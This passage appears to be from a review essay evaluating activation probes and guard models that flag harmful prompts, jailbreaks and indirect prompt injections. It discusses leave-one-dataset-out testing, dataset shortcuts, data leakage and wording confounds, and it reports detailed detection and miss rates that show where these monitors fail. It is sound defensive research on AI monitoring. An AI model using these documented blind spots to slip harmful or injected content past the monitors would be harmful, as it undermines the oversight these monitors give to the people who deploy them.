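Researchers in domain generalization, the study of how models trained on some sources perform on others, have also dealt with this problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the term "oracle selection" for choosing models by their performance on the test environment. They don't consider it a valid way to benchmark because it requires access to that environment. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains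 from specialised methods on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, vanished once researchers stopped selecting models this way.

Two settings leave far less room for this than a whole training procedure does. Liu and colleagues also tried the full grid of settings for the transfer from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and F1 varied by 3.5 points for D²-MLP and 3.3 for D²-TimeAttn. They conclude that their results "do not hinge on which configuration the search happens to return".

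That is convincing about the size of the transfer loss, because no choice of settings in the grid would recover 14.8 points. It is less convincing about the ranking, because D²-TimeAttn leads the best other probes by only 3.1 points in this test (75.3 to 72.2). If the search returned a pair of settings near the top of the range, the worst pair would give about 72.0, erasing the lead. D²-MLP leads by just 1.0 point, well inside its own range. An average pair would probably preserve some of D²-TimeAttn's lead, and on LLaDA-8B-Base the lead on ToxicChat is larger, at 4.3 points. So the design probably does help under transfer, but these numbers don't establish by how much.

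A fairer comparison would give every monitor the same labels from the target dataset. The linear probe could use them to reset its threshold, which might help it a good deal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It recommends recalibrating on one's own data. A company with a few hundred labelled prompts could do so easily, and for that company a score from settings tuned on the target dataset is a realistic forecast, provided the other monitors were tuned too.

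The alternative is to choose the settings on a third dataset, so that no monitor gets any target labels. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* does this with a separate validation environment. Liu and colleagues could have done it with the datasets they already had, by choosing the settings on OpenAI-Moderation and testing on ToxicChat, and then the reverse. Otherwise, using a single pair of settings for both targets would have left less room for a lucky fit. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that selection on target data leaks less information when the same choice has to work for several test domains.

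A probe trained without labels from the target dataset may still have been trained on similar text. WildGuardMix's training split, for example, includes 1,888 prompts from real chats, about 2% of its rows, and this is the kind of text that makes up ToxicChat. Testing on a different dataset may also miss the changes that matter in a product. Kramár and colleagues found that the shift from short inputs to long ones was especially difficult for existing probe designs, and a probe could do well on every short prompt in ToxicChat without being tested on that shift.

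### "Sharply" or "relatively well"

Liu and colleagues and Oldfield and colleagues report similar results on ToxicChat, though they describe transfer differently. Liu and colleagues regard the sharp drop under transfer as an open problem for monitors that read activations, while Oldfield and colleagues say their probes do "relatively well". In macro-F1, the linear probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix scores about 69, and the linear probe that Liu and colleagues tested on LLaDA-8B-Instruct scores 67.8. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe scores about 76, using the standard threshold of 0.5 without tuning on ToxicChat, and D²-TimeAttn scores 75.3.

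The results do differ on OpenAI-Moderation, where the linear probe on Gemma 3 27B scores about 72, about eight points above the one on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Gemma is more than three times as large and, unlike LLaDA, generates one token at a time. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but nobody has run both sets of probes on the same model, so the cause is unknown.

The more favourable description is also based on the probes catching at least 99% of the requests in HarmBench and a high share of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Liu and colleagues had no test set as easy as HarmBench, and they could see how much better the same probes did after training on ToxicChat.

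Probes aren't the only classifiers that transfer poorly to ToxicChat. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, showed that models trained on existing toxicity datasets performed poorly on it, and pointed to the difference between social media posts and chatbot conversations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the input before the probe reads the activations. This makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate across datasets, but the paper doesn't claim to eliminate the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

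Oldfield and colleagues trained none of their Gemma probes on ToxicChat, so the gap between their scores on that dataset and those of probes trained on it is unknown. A macro-F1 of 76 would be good if a polynomial probe trained on ToxicChat reached 80, but poor if it reached 90, as D²-TimeAttn did on a smaller model.

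## Leaving out one dataset at a time

Liu and colleagues tested transfer from one source dataset to two targets, and either target could happen to be unusually hard. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, or LODO, makes every available dataset the target once. With $k$ datasets, a researcher would:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a new probe on the other $k-1$ datasets.
3. Test that probe on the dataset set aside and record the score.
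4. Put the dataset back and repeat with the next one, until all $k$ have had a turn.

Leaving out each of the $k$ datasets in turn gives $k$ scores, each from a different probe. If $S_i$ is the score on dataset $i$, the average is $\bar{S} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i S_i$. The separate scores need reporting too, because a good average can hide a dataset on which the probe hardly works.

Researchers more commonly pool all the datasets and split the pool at random. In five-fold cross-validation, for instance, they divide the pool into five parts and test on each in turn, training on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test sets, so this amounts to intra-dataset evaluation on many datasets at once.

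### How recognising the source can pass for detecting harm

Suppose two sources contribute 1,000 prompts each. In source A, a forum where people swap jailbreaks, 950 prompts are harmful. In source B, a collection of homework questions, 50 are. A probe that detects the forum's style and flags everything from A and nothing from B classifies 950 prompts correctly in each source, so its accuracy is 95%.

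A random split can't reveal this probe's flaw, because the test prompts come from A and B in the same proportions as the training prompts. Separate results for each source would reveal it, since the probe flags all 50 harmless prompts in A and misses all 50 harmful ones in B. Testing on a new source would also reveal it. For example, if half of the new prompts are harmful and all of them read like the forum's prompts, the probe flags everything and gets 50% accuracy.

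### Eighteen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two procedures on 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets. Some datasets contain plain harmful requests or jailbreaks. Others contain attempts to extract a secret password, or indirect prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the model will read. Five contain only harmless prompts. Fomin merged the two password datasets for testing, which left 17 rounds.

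The main probe is linear and uses activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when tested on datasets left out of training one at a time (LODO). The share of harmful–harmless pairs that it ranked wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the gap between random-split and LODO AUROC ranged from 8 to about 17 points.

The 0.996 could largely reflect differences between datasets rather than an ability to detect harm. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, and the largest, BIPIA, is 95% harmful. Based on the published sizes and shares, a classifier that ranked prompts only by the share of harmful prompts in their dataset would get an AUROC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 90%, even though it couldn't tell apart any two prompts from the same dataset. The activations contain most of the information this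 would require. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from layer 31, and it was right 89% of the time.

The results for single datasets under LODO vary widely:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Share harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 30% | 96.7% |
| Jayavibhav | mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 50% | 69.1% |
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
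| InjecAgent | injections in tool responses | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6% |
| Enron | emails | 0% | 82.6% |

On BIPIA, a monitor that flagged everything would score 95%. Fomin also compared each dataset's score with the accuracy when part of that dataset was in the training pool. The difference, which is close to the transfer loss in the last section, was 1.2 points on SafeGuard and 25.4 on Jayavibhav.

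The HarmBench result is surprising because Fomin's probe caught only about 171 of 400 requests, while Oldfield and colleagues' probes caught at least 99% of the benchmark's 200 standard requests. Fomin's 400 also included requests with extra context, but these can't fully explain the gap. Even if all 171 were standard requests, the probe missed at least 29 of the 200. Training data may matter more. WildGuardMix has tens of thousands of harmful prompts, whereas the only dataset of plain harmful requests in Fomin's pool without HarmBench is AdvBench, with 520. The choice of token also made a difference, as recall on HarmBench rose to 65% with the activation at the last token before the model's answer.

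### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe relies on. This is a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. People can often work out what a feature responds to, such as toxic role-play.

Fomin trained a linear probe on these features, took the top 50, and checked how much of each feature's weight remained when one dataset was left out of training. Fourteen of the 50 (28%) kept less than half, and Fomin classes these as shortcuts. Eight of them had little to do with harm, such as those that responded to the signatures in Enron's emails. The other six were clearly more active on harmful prompts, so they would have passed a simple check for correlation with harm. One of these six kept only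 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

The 28% figure depends on the cut-off for calling a feature a shortcut. The share is 14% if a shortcut is a feature that keeps less than 30% of its weight, and 56% if the cut-off is 70%.

When Fomin removed all 14 of these features, the average AUROC under LODO on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, which suggests that they don't cause the gap between the two procedures. In another experiment, Fomin removed from the raw activations the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. Average accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points. Recall rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead barely changed average accuracy.

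The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete the dataset directions. Fomin calls the shortcut analysis diagnostic and doesn't claim that it explains the gap. Using dataset identity as a shortcut raises a probe's score on a random split, but how much of the 8.4-point gap comes from this is still unknown.

### The comparison with guard models

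Fomin also tested three text-based monitors: Llama Guard 3, Meta's smaller Prompt Guard 2, and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether a text is safe. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 68% of indirect injections, while the others caught between 7% and 37%. But the probe also flagged 6.5% of the prompts in the harmless datasets, more than any of the others. The next table gives recall after Fomin moved the probe's threshold to match each monitor's false rejection rate.

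| False rejection rate | Monitor | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
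| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

In the ICLR 2026 abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin concludes that all three existing monitors fail on indirect attacks. This is fair, but the probe also fails on them at Prompt Guard's false rejection rate, and does worse than Prompt Guard. The probe does beat Llama Guard on this collection, though Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations, not for instructions hidden in emails. The judge's 7% is due in large part to its instructions. On a smaller sample, adding three worked examples raised its recall on indirect injections from 11% to 46%, while the probe reached 68% at about the same false rejection rate.

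### Datasets that share texts or generators

LODO tests a probe on unfamiliar data only if the held-out dataset is independent of the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of the collection consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts in the harmless-only datasets. LODO does not eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin argues. If the same prompt is in Dolly and another dataset, holding out Dolly leaves the other copy in the training data. Scores on the harmless datasets may therefore be a little high. The duplicates don't affect recall, because the audit found no harmful ones.

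Overlap is harder to notice when one dataset includes prompts from another. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a classifier trained on one public dataset and a defence tested on 200 prompts from a second collection. The jailbreaks in the training dataset came from that second collection, and the paper gives this as a reason for choosing it.

Some datasets also contain many near-identical prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that the prompts in one released set of attacks all make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The paper's replacement set has 850 different requests, but 520 of them come from AdvBench, so it would be a poor test for any probe with AdvBench in its training pool.

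Researchers can catch near-copies by grouping them before splitting the data. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) puts two prompts in the same group if at least 80% of their combined text fragments appear in both, and keeps each group on one side of the split. This grouping turns 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use a similar threshold to test their own detector, and also look for prompts that appear in several datasets with conflicting labels.

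Copied text is only part of the problem. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined PIGuard, a text-based detector of prompt injections. PIGuard's public training data include 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half of BIPIA and none from the test half. PIGuard still caught 95.1% of test-half injections at a false rejection rate of 1%, compared with 97.9% when both halves were included. The same generator produced both halves, and the attacks appear in the same kinds of emails and tables. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents that use tools, PIGuard caught 2.1%.

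PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Zhuowen Liu placed all 62 inside product names returned by a shopping tool, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing new ones. Having trained on the same text gave PIGuard no advantage in a new setting, although it easily caught new text from a familiar generator. PIGuard isn't a probe, but the same could easily happen in LODO, so it would make sense to hold out all datasets from one generator together.

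### A new sample or a new task

Holding out a dataset can also change the task. The prompts in Mosscap, one of the password datasets, try to make a model reveal a password it was told to keep secret. With both password datasets held out, the probe has to recognise an attack defined by a rule that may not appear in its training data. Misses on these prompts show a gap in coverage, but they are weak evidence of how well the probe recognises the attacks it learned.

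Fomin tested a stricter version of leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation that holds out a whole category of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% under LODO to 45% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, it fell by only about one percentage point, so the probe had apparently gained little from training on other datasets in those categories. Fomin regards LODO as a practical compromise between this test and a random split.

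The near-perfect result on InjecAgent has the opposite problem. All its prompts are attacks inside tool responses, and none of the five harmless datasets consists of tool responses, so a probe that flagged every tool response would get 100% recall. With Qwen-3.5-2B in place of Llama, recall on InjecAgent was 0%. Harmless tool responses are a necessary control. Zhuowen Liu ran 15 text-based detectors on harmless tool responses, and the share flagged ranged from none to over 90%. One detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 67% of the harmless outputs from a customer-service benchmark.

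### Datasets with only one class

AUROC compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it can't be computed for a dataset with only one class. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 rounds before computing the 0.912. But those scores come from 17 different probes, and a 0.7 from one may not mean the same as a 0.7 from another. If the probe tested on one dataset gives low scores to everything, that dataset's attacks rank below harmless prompts from other datasets, even if the probe separates the two classes perfectly within the dataset. The probes in a random split all train on nearly the same mix, so their scores are more comparable. Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from differences in scale between probes.

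Scale doesn't explain the whole gap. BIPIA has both classes, and the AUROC on BIPIA alone was only 0.655 under LODO. When Fomin excluded BIPIA and every one-class dataset, the gap between the two procedures still averaged 12.5 points across the remaining five.

David and Fomin later tried another solution in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ranking each held-out dataset's harmful prompts against one fixed pool of harmless prompts. This gave an AUROC for nine datasets instead of four. For a plain linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench. Using one pool makes the datasets easier to compare, but the harmful and harmless prompts now mostly come from different sources, so a difference in style can again help the probe. Averaging only over datasets with both classes, as Goehausen and Sousa do, avoids this problem but leaves fewer datasets.

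Like D²-Monitor, Fomin's probe benefited somewhat from target labels, because its layer and token position are ones that did well under LODO itself. On Llama, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations of layer and token position.

Fomin recommends reporting leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results alongside cross-validation, and acknowledges that LODO assumes the datasets are meaningfully different. LODO also can't reveal a cue that all the datasets share, such as the telltale words whose removal made the probes' performance collapse in *The Illusion of Intent*. Zhuowen Liu recommends that developers audit a detector's training data and test the detector on the outputs of their own agent's tools.

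## Whether probes detect harm or wording

To look for cues that all the public datasets share, a researcher can remove the harm from a prompt and keep its wording, or keep the harm and change the wording, and see which edit affects the probe. In *False Sense of Security* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues made the first kind of edit, ran several other tests, and concluded that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their evidence that wording affects probes is strong, but their claim that this is a flaw of probes in general is weaker because of how they assembled their training data.

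### High scores on one pair of datasets

Wang and colleagues built each training set from a harmful dataset and a harmless one, with at most 500 prompts from each. In many experiments the harmless dataset was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained it on the LLM's last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. They tested seven LLMs with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same two datasets, counting harmful and harmless prompts together.

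To test the probes on unfamiliar data, Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca plus one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly. They report accuracy for all three test sets. Every request in AdvBench and HarmBench is harmful, so accuracy on those sets is the same as recall. Dolly contains no harmful requests, so accuracy there is the share of requests that the probe lets through. For three of the seven models, the table gives recall on the harmful sets and the false rejection rate on Dolly.

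| Model | Harmful training source | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
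| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

Across all seven models, recall ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench. In three of the six rows above, the probe flagged ordinary prompts more often than HarmBench's requests for help with crimes and weapons.

Different ideas of what counts as harmful can't explain these misses, because the monitored models themselves could identify the missed requests as harmful. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the LLMs whether each prompt was malicious, the models flagged at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99% of AdvBench, and wrongly flagged almost nothing in Alpaca or Dolly.

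Oldfield and colleagues' probes caught nearly all of HarmBench's standard requests, so the misses by Wang and colleagues' probes may come from their training data or from reading only the last token.

### When the source gives away the label

Wang and colleagues used one source per class in each training set, so any consistent difference between the two sources, such as sentence form, predicts the label perfectly.

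If all 400 harmful prompts in a training set are questions and all 400 harmless ones are commands, the rule "flag every question" is 100% accurate on that set. If a developer adds 200 harmless questions and 200 harmful commands, the same rule gets only 800 of 1,200 prompts right, or 67%, and training will favour a more accurate rule. A mixed dataset such as WildGuardMix makes many such rules less accurate at once, because its harmful and harmless prompts come from the same kinds of sources.

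The probes may have learned to flag questions instead of harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca are commands. A probe that flagged questions would miss nearly everything in AdvBench and HarmBench, the two harmful test sets, and would flag some of Dolly, which contains both questions and commands. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for probes that flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

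The choice of test sets also makes the collapse look larger. A probe that had learned something irrelevant would still get about half the prompts right on a balanced test set, but it can score zero on an all-harmful one. Recall at one threshold is weak evidence of how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. With ForbiddenQuestions, the Gemma 3 27B probe flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly, so its AUROC on those two sets could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. A lower threshold might catch some of the HarmBench requests, but the probe would still wrongly flag more than a tenth of Dolly.

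Wang and colleagues checked whether the choice of layer, model or classifier could explain the collapse. They trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval using the first, middle and last layers of three models. Recall on AdvBench was 23% to 33% with the first layer, 32% to 46% with the middle one and 34% to 43% with the last. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or refuse requests, gave similar results. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the SVM on edited prompts.

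The paper concludes from these checks that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". The checks do make it unlikely that the layer or the type of classifier is the cause. But every probe in these experiments was trained on one harmful and one harmless source, and the paper reports no comparison with a mixed training set or with activations averaged over the whole prompt. The same results would be expected if the training data were the cause.

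### What a word counter can match

If a probe understands harm, Wang and colleagues reason, it should easily beat a classifier that only counts words. They compared their probes with Naive Bayes, which estimates how common each word or short phrase is in each class and adds up the evidence:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_g n_g(x)\,\ln\frac{P(g\mid \text{harmful})}{P(g\mid \text{harmless})}$$

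Here $n_g(x)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$, a sequence of one, two or three words, occurs in prompt $x$. If "hack" is 20 times as common in the harmful source as in the harmless one, each occurrence adds $\ln 20$, or about 3, to the score. Word order affects the score only within an n-gram.

Naive Bayes, trained and tested on the same pairs of datasets as the probes, classified 84% to 100% of prompts correctly across both classes, and more than 95% for most pairs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier similarly reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets. On sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is positive, the same kind of classifier reached 0.83, while a probe reached 0.97.

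These results show that the tests are easy, but not that the probes rely on word counts. A probe that recognised harm perfectly would get about 100% on AdvBench against Alpaca, but so would one that recognised only the verbs most common in AdvBench. Similar error rates wouldn't show that two classifiers use the same cue either, since each could make four mistakes on the same 200 prompts and the mistakes may all be on different prompts. To find out which cue a probe relies on, researchers need prompts for which harm and wording predict different labels.

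### Harmless requests in harmful wording

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful requests while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests and either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the cleaned requests. The paper defines accuracy inconsistently, but its follow-up experiment only makes sense if accuracy is the share of cleaned requests that the probe did not flag. Accuracy ranged from 8% to 37%, which on that reading means the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests.

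GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing the sentence pattern but not the meaning. The share that the probes correctly let through rose to between 83% and 100%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with HarmBench and Alpaca as training sources, look like this:

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | nearly all flagged | not tested |
| Harmless request | 79% flagged | 2% flagged |

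The bottom row is good evidence that wording alone can change the probe's decision. But the table has no result for reworded harmful requests, so we can't tell how much the probe also responds to harm. If it flagged most of them, it would be detecting harm and giving false alarms on suspicious phrasing, but if it flagged only 2%, it would be useless. GPT-4o's phrasing may also resemble Alpaca's, since a language model wrote Alpaca's instructions too. Paraphrasing the harmful requests with GPT-4o would have controlled for this.

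The cleaned prompts were also an unusually hard test. The published HarmBench percentages are consistent with testing on all 200 requests, not only the 40 that a 20% split would hold out. If the other 160 were in the training data, most of the cleaned prompts were near-copies of requests that the probe had learned to flag. The training data also had no harmless prompts in the same style for the probe to learn from.

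In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test. Schwarz used language models to write pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in a similar form, then reviewed every pair by hand. One request might be about deploying malware, for example, and the other about analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained probes for five LLMs on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests. Two word-based classifiers trained on the same prompts served as controls.

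The next table compares results on an easy test and on 70 of the matched pairs. The easy test is to distinguish AdvBench prompts from the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Measure | Probes | Word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, AdvBench against harmless XSTest | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| AUROC, matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
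| Matched harmless requests flagged | 69–99% | 66–80% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 0–1.2% | 0.8–4.8% |

On the easy test, the probes barely beat the word-counting classifiers. Both did much worse on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but the probes were still clearly better. They scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs, so they did pick up something about harm. However, a harmless request about malware scored higher than a harmful request on some other topic, so no single threshold can separate the two classes well. The threshold that Schwarz carried over from AdvBench flagged nearly every request on a dangerous topic.

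Other classifiers on the same activations missed many harmful requests instead, catching only 20% to 67% of them while flagging at most 21% of the matched harmless ones. A probe's errors on unfamiliar prompts thus depend partly on how the developer fits it, even with the same training data and LLM.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

XSTest is a common test for false alarms triggered by single words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless prompts, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2%. Both used small public training sets, but Schwarz read a different layer in each model, took the highest value of each activation entry over the prompt's tokens, and used another kind of classifier and threshold. Nobody has worked out which of these differences matters most, so a developer can't assume that a probe with another design would also flag 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

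A low false-positive rate on XSTest is only weak evidence that a probe will spare harmless requests, since Schwarz's probes had a low rate there but flagged most of the matched harmless requests. Probes can also wrongly flag ordinary conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that relied heavily on a few domain keywords and flagged players discussing game strategy.

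XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on the harmful and harmless prompts together, so an alarming word alone no longer indicated the label. He sorted the 450 prompts into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterpart, and tested each probe on a group it hadn't trained on. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the last eight tokens, at a layer chosen using only the training groups.

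He then trained the probe on all of XSTest and tested it on 655 harmful prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors. The last two columns show how many of each the probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmful flagged | Alarming but harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
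| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier, which counts short strings of characters, by 0.15 to 0.20, and they scored higher in all eight groups for all four models. A classifier that counts words has little information about words that appear only in the held-out group, whereas an LLM already represents the difference between a process and a person. These results are evidence against the idea that probes only detect keywords.

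On OR-Bench, the probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it is too small to be sure the probe is better. The probes' performance fell more than the classifier's did, so part of what they had learned was specific to XSTest. Some of the false alarms may come from debatable labels, since OR-Bench's own moderation process decided which prompts were harmless. But a great many labels would have to be debatable to account for false rejection rates this high.

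How well these probes score depends heavily on the harmless prompts in the test. Tsatsos also ran them on 500 Alpaca instructions, and they flagged 0% to 3%. With Alpaca as the harmless class, their AUROC for the same harmful prompts was 0.944 to 0.998. The Llama probe therefore looks near-perfect when tested against Alpaca, but its AUROC of 0.669 against the other harmless prompts is barely better than that of a character count.

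Tsatsos's probes were trained on fewer prompts than most of Wang and colleagues', yet they caught more than half of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar dataset. The test sets differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, this suggests that probes trained on few prompts can catch some harmful prompts in a new dataset if the harmful and harmless training prompts share a vocabulary and source.

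### The same probe on a successor model

Tsatsos tested whether probes still work after a model update by applying each one, unchanged, to two models built from its base model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on text written by its larger model R1.

On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. On OR-Bench, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. These changes are small, even though the training clearly altered the activations, rotating the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one by 17° to 35°.

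A rotation of this size costs less than one might expect. If the two classes form equal round clouds and their difference turns away from the probe's weights by an angle $\theta$, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, which is 87% at 30°. Tsatsos estimated the actual separation $d'$, the distance between the average scores in units of their spread, from

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

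where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the rotation probably lies in directions that the probe ignores, since its score depends only on movement along its own weight vector. With four model families, Tsatsos treats this as exploratory.

Although AUROC stayed stable, the same probes flagged more harmless prompts on the distilled models. They flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores of many harmless prompts had risen above the threshold.

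A probe that survives a model update does not necessarily detect harm, because a direction that represents alarming language could survive just as well. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety direction.

### Controls for wording

The easiest control to run is a text-only baseline, a word-based classifier trained on the same prompts as the probe and tested on the same target dataset. If the two perform equally well, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. The comparison is most useful when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), for example, a word-based classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations as an attention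 probe did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

The baseline should also include cues other than wording that might reveal the label, such as position in the conversation, which a word-based classifier would miss. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to detect indirect prompt injections in the tool outputs an AI agent reads. A classifier using only seven numbers, which described position in the conversation and text lengths, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

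Harmless prompts that match an attack in topic and form show whether a probe responds to the harm itself. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the conversations without an injection and 98% of the harmless notices. After Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data, these figures fell to 17% and 11% in applications that the probes had trained on. The new data also cut a text-only classifier's false alarms on the harmless notices from 81% to 4%, which indicates that much of the problem came from the original training data rather than from the use of activations.

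Schwarz's probes also improved when trained on matched pairs, reaching an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. But text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.865 to 0.955, and on the main set of 70 pairs Schwarz found no clear advantage for activations over text. The language models that wrote the pairs apparently introduced their own differences in wording between harmful and legitimate requests. Matched prompts therefore need a text-only baseline too, because a probe may learn only how one generator phrases legitimate requests.

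Wang and colleagues' experiment lacks a test with paraphrases that change a prompt's wording but keep its meaning. In such a test, the same model should reword both harmful and harmless prompts, so that its style doesn't predict the label. The researcher should report recall and the false rejection rate before and after rewording, using the same threshold. Someone also has to check that each reworded prompt still asks for the same thing. The game-world rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench wouldn't qualify, because a request about a fictional crime may be harmless.

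## How thresholds, prevalence and averages can hide weak detection

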